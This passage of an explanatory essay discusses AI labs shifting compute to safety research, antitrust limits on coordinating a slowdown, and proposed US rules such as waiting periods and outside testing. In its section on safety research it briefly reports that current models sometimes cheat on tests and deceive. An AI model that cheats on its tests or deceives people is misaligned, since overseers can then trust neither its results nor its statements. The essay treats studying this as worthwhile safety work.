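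Investors have been less hostile than one might expect. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay and the transfers. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before and may have been recovering anyway. A six-week delay also leaves the company's growth plans intact, and investors might react very differently to a permanent cut in the compute available for new products. According to Axios, about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a loss of confidence would affect many people besides the labs' own shareholders.

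### Can safety researchers use that much compute?

Managers could reasonably ask whether a safety team would waste the chips. Some of the best safety research needs careful thought and small experiments, and a team whose budget quadruples in a year is likely to fund weak projects.

The Superalignment team had the opposite problem, with ideas it lacked the resources to test. The case for spending more has grown stronger since then. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too simple to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models sometimes cheat and deceive, so researchers can study how that starts and what stops it. He believes even an extra year or two of such work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce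 the risk.

Amodei has a reason to describe these models as useful for safety, because his company sells them. But OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest run until smaller experiments had produced more evidence of alignment also supports his view. The main constraint may now be a shortage of people who can design good experiments, so Anthropic's transfer of senior staff could matter more than transferring an equal percentage of chips. A plan can address the uncertainty by making each quarterly increase depend on whether outside reviewers find the results of the previous one worthwhile.

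Useful safety research can also speed up capabilities. For example, a method that stops a model from cheating on its tests makes it both safer and better at real work. This overlap would reduce the delay in the calculation and make management more likely to accept the plan. The drafters might regret that, because a plan intended to give safety research time to catch up could speed up capabilities instead. The separate account for mixed work at least lets outsiders see how much of the effort serves both purposes.

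### Slowing down together

If every leading lab moved the same share of compute to safety at the same time, each would be delayed by a couple of months, but none would lose its position relative to the others. This is why both employees and executives keep bringing up coordination.

American antitrust law makes it risky for the labs to arrange this shift among themselves. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are usually severe with competitors who agree to limit what they produce. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

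Public support alone should not be enough to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting an actual agreement, since competitors often act alike for independent reasons. Altman may have made the plaintiffs' task a little easier. A week before the suit, an interviewer asked him why he didn't sit down with the other chief executives and make a plan, and he declined to "pre-announce private discussions" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Private discussions would not by themselves amount to an agreement, but a lawyer would want to know what the executives discussed.

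Antitrust law treats some forms of coordination more leniently than others, and employees could draft their plans with that in mind. A lab that moves its own compute for its own reasons has made no agreement with competitors. Adopting a common method for measuring safety compute would probably also carry fairly little legal risk, because each lab would still choose its own share. A promise to devote 20% of compute to safety only if two named rivals do the same looks much more like an agreement to limit output. Antitrust law also generally protects competitors who lobby together for legislation, even if it would restrict competition. Labs could therefore jointly ask Congress to impose a rule that would be legally risky to agree on privately.

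Amodei's November proposals are a request of this kind. He still thinks a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants a law that requires risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators for companies at or near the frontier. It would also make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and stop it from training or deploying models beyond set thresholds unless safety had advanced to match. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could lengthen over time.

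None of these rules sets a share of compute for safety, but two could shift compute toward it indirectly. During the waiting period, a lab could presumably still use its best model for safety research, as Anthropic can now, but for little other research. The thresholds might have a bigger effect. If a lab can't train its next model until it has shown progress on safety, its managers need that progress to sell anything new. Arms workers who wrote conversion plans had no such rule to create a buyer for what they proposed.

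Critics may suspect that the leading company wants rules that keep it in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives drive a dangerous race but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. The waiting period partly addresses this concern because it would mostly bind whoever had the most capable model. The thresholds would be easier to abuse because labs would know much more than officials about what counts as adequate progress on safety.

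China is the remaining difficulty for a purely American arrangement. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A delay of 2.2 months would use up between about a fifth and just over a third of that. He would defend the lead with tighter export controls while seeking international coordination on safety.

### What Washington might require

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government has so far relied on the voluntary September accord, which Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

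*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would place AI companies under a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people. Such a duty could give an employee-drafted plan more influence than the employees expect. If a model later caused serious harm, the victims' lawyers could show the court a costed proposal from the lab's own staff that might have prevented it. A board that knew this would need good reasons to reject the proposal and would want to record them in writing.

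The same draft would override state AI laws, possibly including the Illinois audit requirement. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. OpenAI also wants mandatory national rules based on what models can do. Until Congress passes them, it is backing state bills, including one in California on standards for AI auditors, and it intends to develop voluntary standards with other labs "with or without government support".

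Prospects for a law are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), but President Trump can veto what they pass. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails, while *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

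Employees at a single lab could begin without waiting for Congress or rival labs. On the same assumptions, raising safety research from 5% to 10% of compute would put a lab about three weeks behind, half the delay Anthropic has already accepted. Employees could ask for that increase first, along with a published baseline. If the lab refused to publish even the baseline, they would know it wasn't ready to be held to a larger promise.
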